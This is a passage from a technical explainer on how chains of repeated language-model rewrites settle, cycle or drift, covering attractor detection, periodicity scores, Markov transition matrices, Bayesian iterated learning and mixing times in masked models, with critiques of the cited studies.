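Tacheny combines the step distance and the spread into a procedure for finding where a chain settles. It goes through the chain in order and adds texts to a cluster as long as each has a calibrated similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before and lies within a chosen radius of the cluster's centre. The procedure allows two violations in a row, leaving those texts out when calculating the centre. At the third, it closes the cluster and takes its centre as the attractor.

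A chain is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillatory if it alternates among a finite number of clusters, and exploratory if it never settles in a stable region. Tacheny tested two instructions on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at a temperature of 0.8. The first instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping exactly the same meaning. The second was to summarize the text in one sentence and negate its main idea in an abstract way. Both chains started from the same sentence about music connecting people and ran for 50 steps.

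| | Rewrite more fluently | Summarise and negate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the source | settles near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters at radius 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Clusters at radius 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters at radius 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

The instruction clearly matters here, but the number of attractors in the rewriting chain ranges from one to five, depending on the radius. At the middle radius, the clusters cover steps 0 to 18 and steps 21 to 50, and about 30% of the texts in each cluster are violations that the procedure allows. The first cluster includes the source sentence, so by this definition the chain began inside an attractor.

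The experiment ran only one chain per instruction, so it cannot test whether chains with different starting texts are drawn toward the same endpoint. A rewriting chain told to preserve the meaning exactly would almost certainly have ended somewhere else if it had begun with a sentence about tax law.

The absence of clusters in the negation chain is ambiguous too. A chain that alternates between two very different texts fails the similarity condition at every step, so the procedure finds no cluster and the chain looks exploratory. The procedure can detect oscillation only if the chain stays in each region for several steps. This matters especially for negation, because negating a claim twice may bring it back. The low similarity to the source suggests that the chain did not keep returning to the sentence about music, but it might have alternated between two later claims.

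### Cycles that neighbouring texts hide

Comparing texts two steps apart can distinguish a cycling chain from a wandering one when their step distances are the same. Suppose one chain alternates between two directions 60° apart, while another turns 60° in a fresh direction at each step and never comes back. Both have a step distance of 0.5 every time. The distance between texts two steps apart is 0 for the cycling chain and, in a space with many dimensions, about 0.75 for the wandering one.

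Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a large scale in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had eight models, the newest from 2024, paraphrase human-written texts 15 times in succession. The main English set contained 1,000 sentences, and they also used 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. At each step the model produced ten candidate paraphrases, and the researchers used the most probable one as the next input.

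They measured wording instead of meaning, using edit distance: the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If d is this distance and M is the number of paraphrases, their periodicity score is

τ = 1 − [d(T(3), T(1)) + d(T(4), T(2)) + … + d(T(M), T(M−2))] / (M−2)

where T(i) is the i-th paraphrase. With 15 paraphrases, the score averages 13 comparisons and leaves out the human-written source. On English sentences it was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.72 for Llama3-8B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B and 0.60 for Llama3-70B.

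These scores alone do not establish a cycle, because a text that stops changing has a perfect score of 1, and one that changes very little at each step also has a high score. The distances between every pair of steps, plotted as a grid, are better evidence. Wang and colleagues found alternating stripes in this grid, which show that even-numbered paraphrases resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones. In one chain about the filibuster, the seventh and ninth paraphrases differ by a single word. Both call the filibuster a "safeguard" against "dominating" the minority, while the eighth uses "protection" and "overpowering".

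The researchers also used perplexity to measure how predictable each text was. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token in a text, so a perplexity of 1 means complete certainty. Forward perplexity, which is calculated for a paraphrase given the text before it, soon fell to a low level. Reverse perplexity, which is calculated for a text given the paraphrase that followed it, started high and then fell until it nearly matched forward perplexity.

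Reverse perplexity bears directly on cycles. The instruction is the same at every step, so if a model could easily have produced text 7 from text 8, something close to text 7 is a likely choice for text 9. An exact return is less likely. With GPT-4o-mini on paragraphs, perplexity was about 1.19, a typical token probability of 0.84. At that rate, a 20-token sentence would come back word for word about 3% of the time. (Low perplexity in both directions is also what one would see in a text that has stopped changing, so this measure needs the stripes beside it.)

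Wang and colleagues then tried to break the cycle. It persisted when they chose at random among four paraphrasing instructions at each step, and when they alternated among four models. Raising the temperature made texts differ more, but the alternation continued until the output became nonsense. A more elaborate instruction that required grammatical variety reduced the score from 0.80 to 0.67. At that score, texts two steps apart are still only 0.33 apart on average, about half the 0.68 distance that a direct paraphrase produces.

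They also altered 5% of the text after every step. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms, to 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 with swapped words. Some of this fall may come directly from the alterations. If the compared texts include them, changing 5% of each text can increase the distance between the texts by up to about 0.10, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

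Changing the rule for choosing among the candidates did reduce the periodicity. Selecting the least probable paraphrase weakened the cycle but lost some of the meaning, while selecting one at random weakened it with little loss of meaning. So always taking the most probable candidate, as the main experiment did, helped sustain the cycles it found. An ordinary relay of agents, in which each agent samples one answer and passes it on, should cycle less.

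Other tasks gave scores from 0.65 for making a text more formal to 0.87 for translating back and forth. Wang and colleagues attribute these scores to invertibility, meaning that each task can lead back to its own input. But the translation score partly follows from the task's design, because a chain that alternates between two languages must return to the first at every second step.

Their most useful variation for anyone designing a measurement gave the model the last two texts and required the next one to differ from both. The chains then repeated with a period of three. A score based on texts two steps apart would have missed this, so it is safer to compute the average distance for several separations:

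D(k) = average over t of 1 − cos(e(t), e(t−k))

If a chain cycles, the distance between its embeddings dips when they are one period apart, or a multiple of it. Chains of computer programs allow a stricter test. Gurkan and colleagues turned each chain into a graph, with a node for every distinct program and an arrow for every change, and searched the graph for closed loops of any length. Prose rarely repeats word for word, so using this search on ordinary text first requires a rule for when two texts count as the same. One option is to treat clusters of embeddings as the states of a Markov chain.

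Read together, the distances separate patterns that each one alone confuses:

| Pattern | One step apart | Two steps apart | From the source | Between chains from different sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chain rests at its own text | near 0 | near 0 | levels off | stays high |
| All chains rest at the same text | near 0 | near 0 | levels off | falls to near 0 |
| Chains keep rewording in a shared region | steady, above 0 | similar | levels off | falls to the level within a chain |
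| Cycle of two texts | high | near 0 | alternates or stays level | depends on the cycles |
| Steady drift | low | higher | keeps rising | may rise, fall or stay |
| Wandering | high | as high or higher | becomes high | stays high |

The last column is harder to interpret for cycles, because two chains in the same cycle can be out of phase, with one at the first text whenever the other is at the second. Their distance at the same step is then high, but shifting either chain by one step brings it down to near 0.

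### Long conversations that stay near their start

The longest runs come from conversations, where each model sees much more than the last message. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, put three copies of a model together and told them they existed in an infinite space without rules and could do as they liked. In each round, the copies spoke in random order and reacted to one another. They saw the recent conversation and older messages retrieved by a search of their memory. The researchers ran each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times for 1,000 rounds.

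The researchers embedded the text in blocks of ten rounds and computed three of the distances above under other names. "Within-run semantic diversity" is the distance from the first block, "divergence degree" is the distance between neighbouring blocks, and "cross-run semantic diversity" is the distance between runs at the same block. The models themselves wrote the first block, which serves as the source.

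The last 500 rounds were at an average distance of 0.192 from the first ten. In that second half, the distance grew by only 0.0011 per 100 rounds, which is indistinguishable from zero. Meanwhile, the agents kept using new words. Kong and colleagues call this combination semantic collapse and describe it as convergence.

A conversation that barely moves would also stay at a low distance from its start. In the example with angles, chains A and B both levelled off near 0.2 from their sources and never approached each other. The low distance between runs doesn't show whether they converged or barely moved, because all runs of a model began with the same instruction and differed only in the agents' names and the random draws. The runs had no large initial gap to close, whereas conversations on very different topics would have.

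Some of the results are evidence against a common end point. A classifier trained on separate 200-round conversations identified with 97% accuracy which model had written a round, and it was no less accurate late in the long runs than early on. When Kong and colleagues grouped each model's blocks by similarity, the groups corresponded more closely to individual runs than to early or late phases. Some groups recurred in several runs, though, and the centres of different groups were only 0.162 apart on average.

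Better support for narrowing comes from measures that don't refer to the start. One is the Vendi score, an effective number of different texts in a set. Take m embeddings of length one, put all their pairwise cosines in a matrix, and divide the matrix by m. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ then add up to one, like probabilities, and

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two texts with cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1+c)/2 and (1−c)/2. The Vendi score is 1 if the texts are identical, 1.38 if their similarity is 0.8, and 2 if it is 0. Ten texts that alternate between two unrelated ones also score 2, so the score can show how few texts a cycle contains. But it ignores order, so five copies of one text followed by five of the other would get the same score.

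Kong and colleagues divide the score by m. For samples of ten short passages, it fell from 0.716 in the first third of the conversations to 0.696 in the last, with a 95% interval for the change from −0.038 to −0.003. The decline is real but tiny, since ten passages had the variety of about 7.2 unrelated ones early on and about 7.0 later. A separate analysis of word counts, which sorted words into 20 topics, found a larger decline. The effective number of topics in a block of ten rounds fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100.

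The researchers compared Reddit threads on six AskReddit questions with discussions of the same questions by groups of three model agents. They cut 20,000 tokens of each discussion into equal pieces. The average distance from the first piece was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models, and the scaled Vendi scores were 0.562 and 0.249. In a set of 20 passages, those scores correspond to about 11 effectively distinct passages for people and 5 for models. Many more than three people contributed to each Reddit thread, and adjusting for this reduced the difference in distance from 0.140 to 0.126 and the difference in Vendi score from 0.313 to 0.225.

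The adjustment also cannot remove a difference in how people reply. People on AskReddit mostly answer the question at the top, so consecutive comments are often independent replies to the same prompt and resemble repeats more than steps in a chain. That alone would make them vary more than turns in a conversation where everyone responds to the last speaker.

The size of the text unit affects all these figures. With blocks of ten rounds, the long conversations stayed within about 0.19 of their start. With single messages, the average distance from the first message was 0.458 by the 92nd message, though in a partly different set of models. A long block averages over many messages, so blocks resemble one another more than single messages do. Distances are therefore not comparable between studies that embed different amounts of text, even if they use the same embedding model.

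Within the long runs, embedding distances track meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances, and their ratings had rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72 with distance. But all of those blocks were coherent text. At a temperature of 2, the agents wrote fragments of many languages mixed with code. Phi-4's vocabulary was about 36 times as large as at temperature 0, yet its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. The embedding model apparently places different blocks of gibberish very close together, so a monitor based only on embedding distances would record a breakdown of the text as strong convergence.

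The 13 kinds of intervention included changes to temperature, new prompts, mixed groups of models and a decoding rule that penalised similarity to recent messages. Without long-term memory, GPT-4-mini's conversations were closer to their starting point and to one another across runs. A single model talking to itself also moved away from its starting point at first and then slowed down, so a plateau does not require exchange between agents.

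Training a model with reinforcement learning to move away from its earlier text was the only intervention that reliably increased the distance between runs. Its measured effect within a run depended on the reference text. Training raised a run's average distance from the first block by 0.403, but the increase was only 0.094, and not statistically significant, when measured from the second block. The trained model had made one early jump and then repeated nonsense that differed between runs. A single jump away from the reference text raises every later distance from it, even if the text stops changing.

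Kong and colleagues conclude that none of the interventions reliably restored coherent variety. Most conditions had only three runs, so this doesn't show that the interventions do nothing. Moving Phi-4 to another framework for running agents raised its distance from the start by 0.200, as much as the average displacement in the long runs, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

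If conversations level off, their early rounds may predict where. Kong and colleagues fitted the curve

D(t) = L·[1 − exp(−g(t−1))]

to the first 50 rounds of each long run, where D(t) is the distance from the first round, L the level at which the curve flattens and g the speed of approach. They then predicted the average distance over rounds 951 to 1,000. The predictions were off by 0.060 on average and had a correlation of 0.69 with the outcomes, so they accounted for about half the variation among the 15 runs. For GPT-5.6 Terra the conversations ended 0.10 further from the start than predicted.

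Part of this success doesn't depend on a theory of convergence, because predicting no further change also works well for a conversation that has levelled off by round 50. The fitted level also measures only distance from the start, so two conversations can both level off at 0.2 in opposite directions, as chains A and B did.

### Do different models end in different regions?

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* compares where different models' conversations end up in embedding space. It runs debates between two copies of the same model, usually for 20 turns, and embeds the final responses, which gives a set of points for each model. A model's basin separation score is the average squared distance from its points to those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance from its points to their own centre. The paper treats a score above one as separation,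 and all eight models score above one, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

The score cannot be below one, however. For two clouds A and B, with spreads W(A) and W(B) and centres a distance g apart, the average squared distance between their points is W(A) + W(B) + g². Dividing by W(A) gives

score = 1 + (W(B) + g²)/W(A)

Two models whose points came from the same region would score about 2. Four of the eight models score lower, which can happen when a widely scattered cloud of points lies near a compact one.

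Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are each other's closest neighbours, so both scores use the same gap, yet Gemini Flash scores 4.08 and GPT-4o mini scores 2.05. Gemini Flash would still score about 3 if their centres were in the same place, because its own cloud is so compact. Comparing the squared gap, g², with the spreads of both clouds would be more informative. For this pair, g² is about 0.078 and the spreads are 0.072 and 0.143, so the two regions are adjacent and probably overlap considerably. The paper has better evidence for separate regions in its plots, where debates that began alike moved apart depending on the model, and in selected debates repeated with three random seeds, which ended in similar regions each time.

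## How can a chain's long-run distribution be estimated?

If a chain's texts fall into a few recognisable kinds, one can count how often each kind changes into another in a single step, and use the counts to calculate how common each kind will eventually be. Unlike a fitted line, this method works when the long-run distribution has two peaks, and it also gives the speed at which the chain approaches that distribution. But the answer often depends on rare changes between kinds, which hardly ever occur in a short experiment.

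### From counts to long-run shares

Every text first needs a state, which can be a cluster of embeddings, a range of scores or a label from a classifier. For example, a classifier might label the product descriptions in a set of chains as neutral, positive or promotional. If 200 steps start from a neutral text, and 160 produce another neutral text, 30 a positive one and 10 a promotional one, dividing these counts by 200 gives the first row of the transition matrix. Repeating this for the other two states gives the remaining rows.

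| From | To neutral | To positive | To promotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Positive | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Promotional | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The stationary distribution is the set of shares that a further step leaves unchanged, so as many texts must enter each state as leave it. Let a, b and c be the shares of neutral, positive and promotional texts. At each step, a fifth of the neutral texts leave that state and a tenth of the positive texts become neutral, so 0.2a = 0.1b, which gives b = 2a. A tenth of the promotional texts leave that state, while 5% of the neutral texts and 20% of the positive texts become promotional, so 0.1c = 0.05a + 0.2b = 0.45a, which gives c = 4.5a. The shares add up to one, so a = 1/7.5. In the long run, about 13% of texts are neutral, 27% positive and 60% promotional.

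The matrix's eigenvalues determine how fast the chain converges. Any difference from the long-run shares is a sum of fixed patterns, and each step multiplies each pattern by its own eigenvalue. One eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the stationary distribution. The other two solve λ² − 1.4λ + 0.475 = 0, so they are about 0.82 and 0.58. The pattern with eigenvalue 0.82 lasts longest, halving every log(0.5)/log(0.82), or about 3.5, steps. This second-largest eigenvalue corresponds to r in the linear model.

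| Step | Promotional share, starting from neutral | Promotional share, starting from promotional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Stating a mixing time requires a threshold for how close the shares must be to their long-run values. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. From the worst starting state, here neutral, this distance falls below 0.25 at step 6 and below 0.01 at step 23. Individual chains keep changing even after the shares across many chains have settled. For example, a promotional text still has a 10% chance of becoming merely positive at the next step.

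### When the long-run distribution exists and is unique

A chain with finitely many states always has at least one stationary distribution. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives two conditions under which there is exactly one and the chain converges to it from any starting state. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not be periodic, meaning able to return to a state only at multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. Both conditions hold if and only if exactly one eigenvalue of the transition matrix has absolute value 1.

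The first condition fails when a chain has two sinks, meaning states or groups of states that it can enter but never leave. The starting text can then affect where the chain ends up, however long it runs. The second condition fails in a strict cycle. Geng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B rephrase the sentence "We begin with a prologue" with no randomness in the choice of tokens, and it alternated between that sentence and one with "start" in place of "begin". Giving each sentence a probability of one half is a stationary distribution for this pair, but the chain never approaches it, because the sentence at each step depends on whether the step number is odd or even.

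In principle, neither problem can occur with plain random sampling. Every token has a probability above zero, so if texts have a maximum length, any text can follow any other in a single step. The chain therefore has a unique stationary distribution and converges to it from any starting text. This guarantee has almost no practical value, because some steps are so improbable that nobody will ever observe them, such as a model returning an unrelated poem when asked to rephrase a recipe. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and may make some texts impossible to reach.

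### Slow passage between regions

Suppose that a chain has only two regions, and that texts move from A to B with probability 0.001 per step and from B to A with probability 0.004. The long-run share of A is the probability of entering it divided by the sum of both probabilities, or 0.004/0.005 = 80%. The second eigenvalue is one minus that sum, or 0.995, so the gap between the current and long-run shares halves about every 138 steps.

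In the long run, 80% of the chains will be in region A and 20% in the other region. But an experimenter who starts half the chains in each region and stops after 50 steps will find only about 57% in A. The chains will appear to have settled by then, because each one fluctuates around a steady level and the split between the regions has hardly changed.

Estimating the matrix helps only if the data include enough crossings. With 100 such chains, about 2,700 steps start in A, and on average fewer than three of them lead to B. An experimenter could easily see one crossing or five, but the estimated long-run share of A would be 92% with one and 68% with five, even if the experimenter knew the return probability exactly. If all chains start in A and none crosses, the estimated matrix does not include region B.

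### Grouping can create memory

A sequence of states, like a sequence of scores, can depend on its earlier history even when each text depends only on the one before it. Suppose half the neutral texts are technical data sheets, which stay neutral with probability 0.98 per step, and half are plain sales copy, which stays neutral with probability 0.5. Neither kind turns into the other, and texts that leave the neutral state do not return. At the first step, 74% of the neutral texts stay neutral. A transition matrix built on that figure predicts that 5% will still be neutral after ten steps, but 41% actually will be, and nearly all of those are data sheets.

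Grouping texts into states is harmless if all texts in a state have the same probabilities of moving to each state. To test this without knowing the hidden kinds, one can split the texts in a state by the state that came before and compare their transition probabilities. In the example, a neutral text that follows another neutral text is more likely to be a data sheet, so it stays neutral with probability 0.82 instead of 0.74. If the chain were memoryless, the two probabilities would differ only by chance.

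Another check is to compare the matrix with observed moves over several steps. For the product descriptions, the square of the matrix gives probabilities of 0.655, 0.23 and 0.115 that a neutral text will be neutral, positive or promotional two steps later, and these can be compared with the observed frequencies. Similarly, the second eigenvalue of a matrix estimated from five-step moves should be 0.82 to the fifth power, or 0.38. If it is 0.7, some property of the texts persists that the states do not capture.

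For text chains, the source text is the obvious possible cause of a departure from the memoryless property, and estimating a separate matrix for each group of source texts would reveal its influence. If the rows differ between groups, using smaller states or including the previous label in the state may restore the property, though each state would then have fewer observed transitions.

### Single sentences as states

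Geng and colleagues used exact sentences as states rather than grouping sentences by meaning. GPT-4o-mini rephrased each of 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and news stories 500 times, at a temperature of 0.7. For each chain, the states were the ten or so sentences that occurred at least five times in the first half, plus a single state for all other sentences. The researchers estimated the transition matrix from the first half of the chain and tested it on the second.

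One of their tests uses return times. In the long run, the average gap between visits to a state is one divided by its share of the stationary distribution. For the product descriptions, the gap would be 7.5 steps for neutral and 1.7 for promotional. The predicted gaps correlated with those in the second half at 0.53 to 0.73 on a logarithmic scale, depending on the collection of texts. The stationary distribution predicted the sentence frequencies in the second half less accurately than the first-half frequencies did. Its median total variation distance from them was 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for the first-half frequencies.

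The transition matrices that Geng and colleagues fitted have spectral gaps (one minus the size of the second eigenvalue) of 0.30 to 0.41. At a gap of 0.30, differences halve in about two steps, so the matrices describe chains that settle quickly. Geng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the chains had not settled, and they also point to a narrow spectral gap. The fitted chains settle quickly partly because the researchers added half a count to every cell to avoid zeros. With 12 states, a sentence that occurred five times contributes five real transitions and six artificial ones, and the artificial ones make the rows more alike. The extra state, which holds 26% to 38% of the long-run share, also hides any slow movement among the rarer sentences.

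A simpler count seems to support their conclusion better. In the last 50 steps, between 66% and 76% of the chains produced at least one sentence they had not produced before. Even this result is ambiguous, because the wording can keep changing long after the distribution of meanings has become stationary.

### Chains of Bayesian learners

For one idealised kind of chain, the stationary distribution follows from theory. Griffiths and Kalish imagine a line of learners, each of whom hears some sentences, infers which language produced them, and speaks that language to the next learner. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability she gives each language before hearing anything. She uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the likelihood, which is the probability of the sentences under each language. This gives her a posterior probability for each language, and she picks a language at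 random according to those probabilities.

The distribution of languages in such a chain converges to the prior. To see why the prior is stationary, suppose that a learner's language h already has the prior distribution p(h), and that she produces data d with probability p(d|h). The pair then has the joint probability

p(h)·p(d|h) = p(d)·p(h|d)

where the right-hand side is the same quantity rearranged by Bayes' rule. The next learner hears d and draws her language from p(h|d), so her language and the data have this same joint distribution. Her language therefore has the prior distribution too. (Statisticians know this alternation as Gibbs sampling and use it to draw from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly.) The sentences also converge, to what one would hear from speakers with languages drawn from the prior.

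The amount of data each learner hears affects how fast the chain converges but not where it ends up. The theorem requires all learners to share the same prior, produce data in the same way, and know how the data are produced. It also requires the chain to meet the two conditions for a unique stationary distribution, and the learners to sample from the posterior instead of choosing its most probable language.

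A two-language example shows how much the sampling assumption matters. Suppose the prior gives the first language 70%, and each learner hears one word, which indicates the right language 90% of the time. If learners sample, a learner taught by a speaker of the first language acquires the second with probability 0.12, and the reverse happens with probability 0.28. The long-run share of the first language is therefore 0.28/0.40, or 70%, as the theorem requires. If learners instead choose the most probable language, they always follow the word they heard, so the long-run shares are 50% each and the prior's bias disappears. With a prior of 95%, they ignore the word and everyone ends up speaking the first language, which exaggerates the bias.

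For a quantity such as the width of a fish, the theory reduces to the linear model, with its fixed point at the prior mean. Xu and Griffiths show that whether people sample affects the chain's long-run spread but not this fixed point. With a prior variance of 1 and a perceptual noise variance of 0.25, the long-run variance is 1.25 if people sample both when storing the width and when redrawing it, 0.69 if they store their best estimate and redraw it with noise, and 0.56 if they store a sample and redraw it perfectly. If they store their best estimate and redraw it perfectly, the chain converges to the prior mean. One can therefore estimate the prior's mean from a chain with some confidence, but not its variance.

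### Does a language model have such a prior?

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to GPT-4. In one task, the model received a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the model predicted again. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, at a temperature of 1, and took the final distribution of answers as the model's prior. They estimated that convergence took between one step, for coin flips, and 11 steps, for film earnings.

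The coin estimate is doubtful. GPT-4 was given the result of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred, and its answer set the probability for the next ten flips. The chains started at probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and gradually spread out until most were near 0 or 1, so their distribution changed greatly after the first step. The researchers describe using a Mann–Whitney test for their causal task, and if they used it here too, it could easily have missed this change. That test detects whether values in one set tend to be higher than those in the other, and a symmetrical spread toward both ends creates no such tendency.

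A stationary distribution should be called a "prior" only if it also explains the model's answers outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths tested this by collecting new judgments about causes from GPT-4 and predicting them with Bayes' rule, using either the elicited prior or a uniform one. The results give some support for the elicited prior, but not much. For causes that produce an effect, the typical error was 0.19 with the elicited prior and 0.21 with the uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26 respectively, but the elicited prior gave a higher correlation (0.79 against 0.72).

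Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation of the coin result. Suppose the model has no prior and just repeats the proportion it sees, predicting 30 heads in 100 after 3 in 10. The count still changes from step to step because ten new flips are drawn at random each time, but once it reaches 0 or 10, it stays there. The final counts of such chains form the same two peaks, which Cui and Yu call a "false prior". Since each draw leaves the average count unchanged, 30% of the chains that start with three heads end with all heads and 70% with none.

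Their test starts chains from different values and compares where they end. On the coin task, GPT-4o-mini failed, and its results matched the formula for a model that repeats the proportion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B passed, but none had peaks at the extremes. The two Claude models centred on 0.5, and Llama favoured low values. On the lifespan task, all six models passed.

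Passing the test does not establish a prior, though. GPT-4o ended near all heads from every start because it avoided predicting zero heads, so all heads was the only state where the chain could get stuck. Cui and Yu do not interpret this as a belief that coins always land heads. Failing is not conclusive either, because a chain that samples but mixes slowly also depends on its start for a long time. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones could show a different pattern.

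Rewriting is further from the theory than either task. Predicting a lifespan involves an unknown quantity, and the program generates the data by a known rule. When the instruction is to make a text more formal, the model has no hidden truth to infer, and nobody has written down a likelihood for it. The stationary distribution can still be called a prior, but calling it that adds nothing to the measurement.

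The theory may not need Bayesian learners. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites work in which learners trained by gradient-based optimisation showed similar dynamics, and attributes this to the combination of imperfect learning and imperfect reproduction. This supports the expectation that chains will reflect the biases of whatever processes them, but it does not show which distribution they will reach. The cited work also concerns learners that change as they learn. So does *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, in which Ren, Guo and colleagues apply iterated learning to models that generate training examples for their successors. Under the sampling theorem, a chain reproduces a bias without strengthening it, so amplification can occur only if at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

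### Traps in repeated problem solving

One can look for regions that chains rarely leave, without estimating the whole distribution. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* for models that repeatedly revise their answers to mathematics problems and games. They call a set of states an attractor if it meets three conditions. From any state in the set, the chain must have a probability below 0.1 of leaving at the next step. The set must also have a basin, a set of states around it from which the chain has a probability above 0.9 of being inside the attractor after some fixed number of steps. Finally, the set must contain no smaller attractor.

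A state can be a peak in the long-run distribution without meeting this definition. In the matrix for product descriptions, the promotional state eventually holds 60% of the texts, but it narrowly fails to qualify because texts leave it with probability 0.1.

The experiment covered 27 combinations of three revision methods, three open models and three sets of problems. The researchers ran three trajectories, or repeats, for each problem. In two methods, a trajectory had 60 answers. In the third, it had five successive states of 12 answers each, and the model saw three answers from the previous state before writing each new one. Another model summarised each answer in four sentences. A clustering algorithm then sorted the embedded summaries into one group for every 12 answers, so 180 answers gave 15 groups. The researchers counted transitions between groups and searched for sets of groups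 that met the definition of an attractor. They also required an attractor to contain at least ten states and fewer than 60% of the groups.

On average, 53.8% of trajectories were in an attractor within the first four states, ranging from 23.3% to 88.7% across the combinations. Any set that includes the starting state satisfies the researchers' basin condition, so a trajectory that never leaves its first answer counts as being in an attractor from the start. In one of their examples, the trajectory starts with the correct answer, 499,000, and keeps repeating it. The 53.8% therefore measures how soon answers stop changing much, whether or not they first moved toward an attractor.

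Three trajectories provide little data for estimating transitions among 15 groups, and a set found by searching the data tends to look more stable in those data than it is. Rance and colleagues checked this by resampling. For each combination, they took 100 states inside attractors, generated a new next state from each, and assigned it to the nearest existing group. Between 92% and 100% of the new states stayed in the same attractor. Repeating the summaries, embeddings and clustering on 100 of the olympiad problems with a new random seed changed the share of early entries by only a few percentage points.

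In the resampling check, the chance of staying in the same region at each step was about 97%, averaged over all combinations. If every state had the same 3% chance of escape, a stay would last about 30 steps, so answers remain in these regions for a long time but perhaps not permanently. Movement between regions is slow enough to matter within the experiment. When Granite 4.1 8B criticised and revised its own answers, two trajectories on the same problem that both ended in attractors ended in different ones 41% to 79% of the time. The problem stayed in the prompt throughout, so this can't be explained by the trajectories having different sources or losing their source. Choosing at random among three models for each call, instead of always using the strongest, lowered the share of early entries into attractors by an average of 21.2 percentage points.

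### Fast and slow mixing in masked models

The most detailed results on mixing times come from masked language models such as BERT, which predict a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins used chains to expose BERT's priors in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022). In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026), Sana, Wolf and colleagues studied a chain in which each step hides one randomly chosen token and draws a replacement from the model's prediction. The model gives every token a positive probability, so the chain has a unique stationary distribution.

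A chain's long-run distribution cannot be taken directly from the model's predictions. Sana and colleagues replaced two words in a sentence in both possible orders and added up the changes in log probability along each route. If the predictions all came from one distribution over whole sentences, the two totals would be equal. In five masked models, they differed on average by 0.64 to 0.80, or a factor of about two in the odds. The difference was zero in GPT-2, which generates text from left to right and defines one distribution over texts.

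Sana and colleagues proved that mixing is fast when the tokens influence one another weakly. For each token, add up the largest changes that each other token could make to its predicted distribution, and let α be the greatest such sum. If α is below 1, the mixing time for n tokens and a tolerance ε is at most

n/(1−α) · [log n + log(1/ε)]

so it grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. For BERT, however, this condition requires a temperature above 10, at which the output is gibberish. In the experiments, chains became fast at much lower temperatures. The researchers ran pairs of chains from different passages, using shared random draws that made the two agree as often as possible, and recorded when they became identical. On RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the change from no meeting within 10,000 steps to quick meetings came at temperatures of about 1.5 to 2, and somewhat higher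 for longer texts.

The chains got stuck at low temperatures. In 30 BERT chains of 10,000 steps at a temperature of 1, Sana and colleagues found 17 traps, which lasted 671 steps on average. The longest, a row of full stops, lasted 4,950 steps, and a sentence about a theme song for Jesus Christ Superstar lasted 650. Their theorem explains why chains get stuck. If every token in a region outscores the replacements that would lead out of it by a margin Δ, the probability of escape per step is at most the vocabulary size times exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. This bound is useless for predicting how long these traps last, because the margins are too small. For the row of full stops, it guarantees only that the mixing time is at least 0.014 steps.

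The chains also passed through recognisable topics. Of the 50 chains that began with other subjects, 46 scored above the baseline for politics at least once. This is weak evidence of a special pull toward politics, because the researchers scored each chain about 50 times and report no comparable count for other topics. The share of time chains spend on each topic would be more informative than whether they ever reach it.

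These step counts do not carry over to chains in which a model rewrites a whole text. A masked-model step changes at most one token, so for a text of 20 tokens, 671 steps amount to about 34 replacements per token. The traps also depend on changing one token at a time. To leave a trap, the chain may have to pass through a sentence with one badly fitting word, whereas a rewriting model can replace the entire sentence at once. The temperature boundary of 1.5 to 2 is also specific to these models and this way of sampling. Whole-text chains can still get stuck for other reasons, for instance because a model asked to improve a text returns it unchanged. Measuring how long they stay stuck requires starting chains in different regions and counting the crossings.

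## How is the loss of the source's content measured?

Divergence from source is how much content a chain has lost, altered or added by a given step, compared with the source text. How quickly a chain settles, if it settles at all, does not determine whether its texts still contain the source's facts. Measuring divergence requires only the source and the text at that step, but the available measures often give different results for which texts have changed most.

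### One passage under several measures

Take this source text:

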